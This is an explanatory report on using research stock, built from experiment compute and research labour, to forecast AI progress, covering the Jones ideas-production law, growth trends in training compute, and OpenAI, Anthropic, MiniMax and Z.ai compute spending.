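# Growth of AI experiment compute and research labour as a basis for forecasting research stock

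## What is a research stock, and what feeds it?

A research stock is the total research effort that a field or organisation has built up over time. Economists use it to explain how technology improves. Each year's research builds on earlier findings, so progress depends on how much work people have already done. Some forecasters apply this to artificial intelligence by estimating how much research has gone into improving AI models, projecting how fast that total will grow, and working out how much better the models should become.

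Research effort is a flow, the amount of work done per year, while the research stock is all the work done up to a given date. Suppose a laboratory does 1 unit of research in its first year and doubles its effort every year after that.

| Year | Effort in the year (flow) | All effort so far (stock) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 |

The fifth year supplies just over half of all the work the laboratory has done. If the managers then freeze effort at 16 units a year, the flow stops growing, but the stock keeps rising, to 47, 63 and 79 units over the next three years. The stock's annual growth rate falls sharply, from roughly 100% in year five to 52%, 34% and 25% after the freeze.

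Research effort in AI combines research labour and experiment compute. Research labour is the work of the people, and increasingly the AI systems, who design, code and interpret experiments. Experiment compute is the processing power used to run those experiments. It is not obvious whose labour and compute to count. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that counting one company's staff and chips omits research done elsewhere that the company also learns from, while counting published papers misses ideas from other fields.

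### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. An AI company uses compute for the final training runs that produce its released models, for experiments, and for serving users. Training and experiment compute make up development compute, which companies tend to record in their accounts as research and development.

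Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute and a little under $2 billion on serving users. The development figure rests partly on a guess, because press reports described $1 billion of research compute as spread over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed that meant two. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final-run share at 9.6% for OpenAI, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

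Newer figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes at most 27% of that to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The latter category combines final training runs, experiments and staff use of Claude, so there is no separate figure for experiments.

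Denain and Wu list several uses of experiment compute: trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes), testing ideas before a company commits to them, and training models that are never released. Much of this compute goes towards avoiding mistakes in the final training run. Nobody can reliably calculate in advance whether a change to a model's design will help, so a researcher trains one small model with the change and another without it, then compares the two. The researcher repeats the test at a larger size because some changes that help a small model do nothing for a big one. Mistakes in the final run are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

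A laboratory needs people to think of a change, write the code and interpret the result, and it needs chips to test whether the idea works. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is a small but unusually well-documented example. Developers propose changes to the program, and the project tests them before adopting them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the number of those tests as its measure of research input. How far extra labour could make up for scarce compute, or the reverse, is contested. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between the two.

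### Software efficiency and effective compute

This research produces better software, which here includes training methods, model designs and data. Forecasters measure the improvement by how much compute it saves. Software efficiency is how much performance a model gets from a given amount of training compute, relative to a base year. If developers can match a base-year model with a ninth of the training compute, software efficiency has risen from 1 to 9.

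Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A laboratory that uses four times the base year's training compute, with software nine times as efficient, has 36 times the effective compute. Its model should perform about as well as one trained with base-year methods on 36 times the base year's training compute.

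That arithmetic assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for large and small models, which may not be true. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A company that adopted the Transformer and then only trained bigger models would see its measured software efficiency rise without any new ideas. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from growth in training compute rather than from the research stock.

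The speed of improvement is uncertain too. The error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year, and most of the estimates leave out much of the progress in post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning after its initial training. The newsletter's best guess is around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Better data may account for most of the improvement, which is a reason to prefer the term "software efficiency" to the more common "algorithmic progress".

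### The ideas-production law

To get from effort to efficiency, most forecasters borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas in a whole economy. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it for AI as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it is rising, E is research effort (the flow), and ∝ means "is proportional to". The rate of improvement depends on how efficient the software already is and how much research is under way, and the two exponents set how strongly each matters.

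The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, so efficiency goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and the yearly improvement shrinks from 100% to 50% to 33%. The higher β is, the faster the team's percentage gains shrink. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes this as plucking the low-hanging fruit.

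The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from doing research in parallel, which Forethought calls the "stepping on toes effect". Twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries in a year, because some duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for the results of others. There is no such loss when λ is 1, but when λ is 0.5 a laboratory needs four times the effort to double its pace.

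The law implies that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's E^λ. Apart from its starting value, A^β is therefore proportional to the sum of all past effort, with each year's contribution discounted for crowding. When λ is 1, there is no discount, so the sum is the research stock itself and A is proportional to the stock raised to the power 1/β. Doubling the stock would then double software efficiency if β were 1, quadruple it if β were 0.5, and raise it by only about 41% if β were 2. For any λ, under steady exponential growth, the ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the research stock doubles. Epoch AI, following earlier economists, calls this ratio the returns to research effort.

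Modellers disagree about what to use for E. Whitfill and colleagues use only experiment compute in their main model, reasoning that chips may be the bottleneck, and add human researchers in an appendix. The simplest model in Epoch AI's article uses only cognitive labour, which, according to the article, overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments are also essential.

The law is also hard to test. A test needs data on how efficiency and effort vary from year to year, but for most kinds of software researchers have only an average rate of progress over several years. That average is a single data point, which, as Epoch AI concedes about four of its own case studies, cannot show whether the equation fits. The law is appealing because it has few parameters and allows for diminishing returns, but it is best treated as a reasonable working assumption.

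### Growth rates and doubling times

Quantities that multiply every year are awkward to compare directly, so forecasters work with logarithms. A quantity's growth rate is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. If a quantity grows by a fixed multiple each year, its growth rate is the natural logarithm of that multiple, and its doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate.

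The growth rates that matter most for the research stock are those of compute and staff. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the training compute of leading models, and 1.6 times a year in OpenAI's staff.

| Multiple per year | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.47 | about 18 months | about 110 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 12 months | about 1,000 |
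| 4 | 1.39 | 6 months | about 1 million |
| 5 | 1.61 | about 5 months | about 10 million |

The gap between the two trends is larger than it looks from their yearly multiples. Four is only two and a half times 1.6, but the growth rate is three times as high, and after a decade the trends differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand. Growth rates are also convenient because they add when two quantities multiply. If training compute grows at 1.39 a year and software efficiency at 0.69, effective compute grows at 2.08, which is a factor of eight a year.

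On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line's slope is the growth rate, and a bend means that growth has sped up or slowed down. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's development compute from 2018 to 2025 on this scale and got a roughly straight line. Alongside it, they plotted the time horizon of OpenAI's models, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. That line was also roughly straight, with nearly the same slope.

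### Why extrapolate the stock

The easiest way to forecast AI capability is to extend its past trend. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, doubled about every seven months, and extending that line gives dates for future capability levels. This method treats the passing of time as if it caused progress. That does no harm as long as compute and labour grow at steady exponential rates, because the research stock then settles into exponential growth too, and a forecast based on it gives the same straight line. For the same reason, past data from a period of steady growth can hardly show whether it is right to forecast from time or from research stock.

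Extending the past trend and applying the Jones law give different forecasts when an input's growth rate changes. Whitfill and colleagues applied the law to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their model, halving the growth of development compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because the slowdown reduces both training compute and the research that improves software. Under the projected slowdown, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the number of researchers keeps growing at its old pace, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

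The paper presents this scenario as primarily illustrative, and it holds only while compute remains the constraint on research. The slowdown has not come yet. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If AI systems take over much of researchers' work, labour could also grow far faster than hiring ever allowed, and the stock would rise above its old trend. A forecaster who models the stock can include either change and calculate how much it moves the dates.

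Extending a capability trend line requires only a record of capability, but forecasting from the research stock requires a history of both inputs and some estimate of β and λ. Training compute is the best documented of these quantities. The theory is based on experiment compute, but forecasters have only a handful of company disclosures about it and otherwise often assume that it has grown in step with training compute.

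## How fast has training compute grown?

Estimates of training compute go back to models from the 1950s, a longer record than for any other input to AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year for leading models, and this is their best evidence that development compute as a whole grows at a constant rate. Outside researchers have had to estimate many of the underlying numbers, so the measured growth rate depends on their methods and on which models they include.

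### Estimating one model's compute

If a developer does not publish its training compute, researchers prefer to count the operations. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

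training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only part of their network for each token, researchers count only the active parameters.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

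Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips sit idle while data moves from memory and between chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database of models, gives ImageGPT as an example. OpenAI reported that training this image model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format, which affects the chip's peak speed.

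The two methods agree fairly well when developers disclose enough detail. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both to five models, and the largest gap between the results is about 40%. The errors are much larger when developers disclose little. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each with 90% confidence. GPT-4 gets the least certain grade because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26.

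When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates already assume a relationship between compute and performance, so they can't be used to study that relationship.

Errors of this size distort a long trend less than a short one. Suppose training compute really quadruples each year, and a researcher overestimates the latest model's compute tenfold. Comparing that model with one from ten years earlier gives growth of about 5 times a year, but comparing it with one from two years earlier gives nearly 13. Fitting a line to many models reduces the effect of individual errors, but it does not remove an error that all the recent estimates share.

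### The published trends

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough public information to estimate how much. Between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold. The doubling time was 3.4 months.

That pace did not last. Lyzhov (2021) found in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021.

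Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, offered an explanation for the disagreement. OpenAI had based its trend on only 15 systems, while they collected 123 from 1952 onwards. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with improvements in computer chips, and about every six months after that. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies also trained a few models using around a hundred times more compute than other models of the time. A single trend line fitted to both groups is too steep if the data end soon after these larger models appear, and too flat if the data start with them.

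Training compute for the large models, taken separately, doubled only about every ten months. That estimate is based on just 16 models, and its uncertainty interval runs from about 8 to 17 months. Sevilla and colleagues also picked those models by intuition and found a statistical rule to justify the choice afterwards.

Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI (2024) replaced that rule with a simpler one, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. They also tracked a wider group of "notable" models, which were highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, were historically important or had many users. From 2010 to May 2024, training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6) and 5.3 a year for frontier models (4.9 to 5.7). Applying the 2022 rule for large models to the same database gives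 3.7 a year. The difference between 3.7 and 5.3 is due entirely to the definition and compounds to a factor of about 36 over ten years.

Training compute for language models grew even faster, at 9.5 times a year from June 2017, but much of that growth was catching up from a low base. After the largest language models reached the frontier in about 2020, their growth slowed to around 5 times a year. Sevilla and Roldán concluded that 4 to 5 times a year best summarises the recent trend.

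Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the five largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in total.

| Source | Period | Models | Multiple per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute | roughly 10 | 3.4 months |
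| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 4.3 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2.3 | 9.9 months |
| Sevilla and Roldán | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 notable models | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Sevilla and Roldán | 2010 to May 2024 | ten largest at release | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | since 2020 | five largest language models | 5 | 5.2 months |

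### One exponential or two?

No single exponential fits the whole record, because growth sped up so much around 2010. Whether growth has been steady since then depends on the models. Sevilla and Roldán compared a straight line on a logarithmic scale with a line that bends once, using the Bayesian information criterion. This score falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

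Adding a bend to the trend for notable models worsened the score by 6 points, so a single exponential describes their growth adequately. For frontier models, a bend at the start of 2018 improved the score by 38 points. Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as very strong evidence.

Some of that improvement came from two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Without them, the gain shrinks to 21 points, but the bent line still beat the straight one in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data.

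Two segments fit the frontier better than one, and growth slowed where they meet. The growth rate since 2018 is less clear. Sevilla and Roldán prefer an estimate of 4.2 times a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), which excludes the two AlphaGo systems. Including them gives 3.3, and excluding them but letting the line jump as well as bend gives 4.8. The bend also improves prediction only slightly. When the researchers fitted each line to part of the data and tested it on the rest, the average squared error fell from 0.53 without the bend to 0.51 with it.

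They suggest, without much confidence, that developers before 2018 were catching up with the hardware already available, and that runs above about 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters. Whatever the cause, the later trend is better for forecasting the research stock, because most of an exponentially growing total comes from its last few years.

Extrapolating from GPT-3 is another way to check the trend. OpenAI trained it on about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released it in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls in the middle of that range. This is a weak test, because the 4-to-5 figure comes partly from models released after GPT-3. A forecaster with only the data up to June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for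 frontier models. Those rates give a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, which contains the GPT-4 estimate, but the upper end is nearly ten times the lower end.

The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of about 4.3 per year.

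### More chips, longer runs and better hardware

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimated the trend in each of these for frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Multiple per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
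| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |

Multiplying the three growth rates gives an increase of 3.6 times a year, below the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three numbers, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation may also have improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

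Of the sources of growth, longer training runs will reach their limit soonest. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs by half every year, and Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions (*Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*). If runs had stayed the same length since 2018, all else equal, training compute would have grown about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.2. To maintain the old growth rate without longer runs, developers would have to add chips faster or spread a run across several clusters.

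Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This is an amortised cost, which spreads the price of the chips over their working life and charges each run for its share. Later estimates are higher, at about 2.8 a year in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) and 3.5 in Epoch AI's current estimate. Spending may have accelerated, or the estimates may differ because they cover different models.

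Epoch AI also estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying that by the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending gives 5.2, close to the measured annual growth in training compute. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest. In the hardware breakdown, more chips and longer runs, the two things extra money buys directly, also account for about three-quarters.

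### What happened after GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out only months earlier.

The article attributes this to a change in how developers train models. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as for the post-training that follows. New post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training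 could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it chose a smaller model.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 was an unusually clear example. If training compute had grown 5 times a year, these models would have used more than fifty times as much as GPT-4. The largest runs stayed close to that trend, but some, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that were not clearly better than their rivals. Forecasters who rely on the growth of the largest runs may therefore overestimate how much compute the best models required.

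Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreement on whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

Epoch AI expected the old trend to resume and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders cannot check its training compute because the developers of that year's leading closed models don't publish those figures. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary that month. If growth had continued at 4 to 5 times a year, the largest run would by then have used five to seven times as much compute as Grok 4. Growth may have slowed, or there may be a larger run that nobody has been able to estimate. The figure of 5 times a year since 2020 is therefore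 good evidence about growth up to 2025 but weak evidence about 2026.

GPT-5 also illustrates a problem with using training compute as a proxy for experiment compute. Its final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

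## How much compute goes to experiments, and has it grown exponentially?

No leading laboratory publishes a figure for its experiment compute, so researchers infer it by subtracting the estimated cost of a company's final training runs from its spending on development compute. They treat the remainder as experiment compute, though it includes everything except the final runs of released models, from planned trial runs to jobs that crashed.

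Outsiders have done this subtraction for three companies, each for about one year. The evidence on growth consists of a reconstructed series for OpenAI and spending figures for a few periods at Anthropic, and neither separates experiments from final runs.

### Subtracting the final runs

Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 total from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The reports put spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is amortised, so the purchase behind it may have been larger. Epoch AI doubled it to $2 billion, guessing that the cost was spread over two years, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion. It combined the two categories because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

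The guess about amortisation doesn't matter much. Development compute comes to $4 billion without it and $7 billion with a four-year schedule. Epoch AI estimates that final runs cost about $480 million, which would be 12% of the smaller total and 7% of the larger.

The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, which it put at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean near $390 million. For the other models, which include GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. Its range for Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would have taken less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so most of OpenAI's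 development compute almost certainly went to something other than its largest final run.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Leaked audited accounts have since provided better evidence on the total. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from these accounts that OpenAI's research and development expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. These figures cover more than compute, since companies also count researchers' pay as research and development. The 2024 figure is large enough to include Epoch AI's estimate, but it doesn't settle the question of amortisation, because an expense account records the yearly charge and not the original purchase.

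MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released in a period starting and ending one quarter later, because companies pay to develop a model before they release it.

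Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final run and convert them into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

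They drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to estimate the uncertainty. In each draw, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, reasoning that market conditions affect all of a company's runs alike. Errors in these two inputs therefore do not average out across models.

| Company | Development compute | Share on final runs | Other development spending per dollar of final runs |
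|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $9.40 |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $7.10 |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $3.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. If they leave the Hailuo models out of the final runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo.

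The totals may also be too low. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside computing providers, not hardware the company owns, so its true final-run share may be lower. For MiniMax, a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million of development compute for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those quarters. If the nine-month figure is right, the yearly total must be higher and the final-run share lower.

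These errors affect the exact percentages much more than the general finding that final runs take a minority of development compute.

### Development compute over time

The longest historical series available for forecasting the research stock is the one by Whitfill and colleagues for OpenAI, which covers 2018 to 2025. They took the company's spending from its Form 990s, the yearly tax returns that American non-profit organisations file, and from Epoch AI's company data, which already separate development compute from the cost of serving users. For 2018 and 2022, they assumed that serving users cost nothing. That is reasonable for 2018, but by 2022 OpenAI was selling access to its models, so the assumption probably somewhat overstates that year's development compute.

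Whitfill and colleagues then converted dollars into FLOP by reversing the method Cottier and colleagues had used to work out the cost of training runs from their FLOP. They divided a year's spending by the price of a chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then multiplied that by the chip's speed and utilisation to get FLOP. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid and how heavily it used them.

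An error in the assumed utilisation affects the estimated growth rate only if its proportional size changes over time. If the assumed utilisation is twice the true value in every year, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. If the assumption is right for 2018 but twice the true value by 2025, the error adds about 0.10 to the yearly growth rate, which would make a true yearly multiple of 3 look like 3.3.

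The resulting line is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, with nearly the same slope as the time horizon, which doubles every seven months. OpenAI's development compute therefore grew very roughly 3.3 times a year. This is the only multi-year series, and it may overstate growth in the field as a whole because it covers one unusually successful company and omits laboratories that grew more slowly or gave up.

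The 2025 figure in the series also needs revising. Epoch AI used projections that put OpenAI's development compute at about $9 billion that year. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion in 2025 for research and development alone, which he thinks was most likely the cost of training models. If he is right, development spending at least doubled in 2025, compared with the 1.8-fold growth implied by the projections.

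Anthropic's accounts provide a second, much shorter history. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to a draft of its prospectus reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). This was more than half of its operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Anthropic later filed the prospectus as a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

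Spending has since grown faster. It rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. An amended filing in November reported $9.9 billion for the third quarter, up 382% on the year before (The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026)). The total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the increase at 329%. The earlier figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from those percentages.

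| Period | Compute and infrastructure, all uses | Same period a year earlier | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $7.33 billion | about $2.4 billion | about 3 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.33 billion | 3.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | about $2.1 billion | 4.8 |
| First nine months of 2026 | $18.8 billion | about $4.4 billion | 4.3 |

Steady exponential growth would give the same multiple in every row, so Anthropic's spending has grown faster than exponentially over this short period. This is limited evidence about research spending, because the totals include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them among training, research and serving.

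Press estimates partly fill this gap. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of the total in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. The second figure is the total minus the full cost of serving paying customers and the highest possible cost of free access. On these estimates, development compute grew about fivefold in a year, faster than total compute.

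Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users in all of 2025. It calls these figures "somewhat speculative", and it derived the serving figure from a reported profit margin. Their total of $6.8 billion is about 7% below the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later reported for compute and infrastructure. The total was therefore fairly accurate, but the accounts do not confirm the split between development and serving.

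Research and development (R&D) expense is a poor substitute for a compute figure. Anthropic's R&D expense was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That is more than the company spent on compute for all purposes, so at least $0.8 billion of it must have gone to something other than compute, and the Tom's Hardware estimate allows for as much as $3.8 billion.

Internal use also makes experiment compute and research labour harder to separate. When Claude writes code for Anthropic's researchers, the chips supply research labour, but their cost appears under compute. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. A forecaster who counts all this compute as experiments and Claude's work as labour would count the same chips twice.

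### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

Most of this evidence is in dollars, but the ideas-production law requires a measure of the research that the dollars bought. The growth rate of FLOP equals the growth rate of spending, minus that of the price per chip-hour, plus the growth rates of chip speed and utilisation. If the computing performance that a dollar buys improves at a steady rate, FLOP grow faster than spending, and their line on a logarithmic scale is steeper than the line for spending but no more curved.

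Prices can also make spending grow faster than chip-hours. In the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion of Anthropic's compute spending was on short-term capacity, which the company called significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Suppose the short-term capacity cost twice as much per unit, and that Anthropic had bought none a year earlier. At long-term prices, the quarter's bill would have been $7.4 billion instead of $9.9 billion, or 3.6 times the bill a year earlier instead of 4.8 times. The factor of two is only for illustration, but any premium would push the result in the same direction.

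OpenAI's growth also depends on whether it is measured in power or computing capacity. The power capacity of its data centres rose 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose 17-fold over the same two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more computing per unit of power.

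Only part of that growth went to research. Development took roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Applying these shares to year-end capacity suggests that development capacity tripled in 2025, while total capacity rose 4.5 times. This is a rough estimate because the shares reflect spending over the whole year, not at year-end. Research and development expense rose 2.5 times over the same year. A forecaster's growth figure for this one company and year could therefore range from 2.5 to 4.5 times, depending on the measure.

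FLOP are also an imperfect common unit, because a chip performs more operations per second when it uses a less precise number format. The H800's peak speed rises by about half when developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, according to Denain and Wu. A laboratory that makes the switch records more FLOP from the same chips and budget, though each operation is less precise.

Experiments also perform fewer operations per chip-hour than final runs. Engineers plan final runs to keep thousands of chips busy for months, whereas during experiments chips sit idle while researchers debug code, restart failed jobs or decide what to test next. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, has low utilisation even in a final run, because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for it than for other training,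 but they give the range as 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

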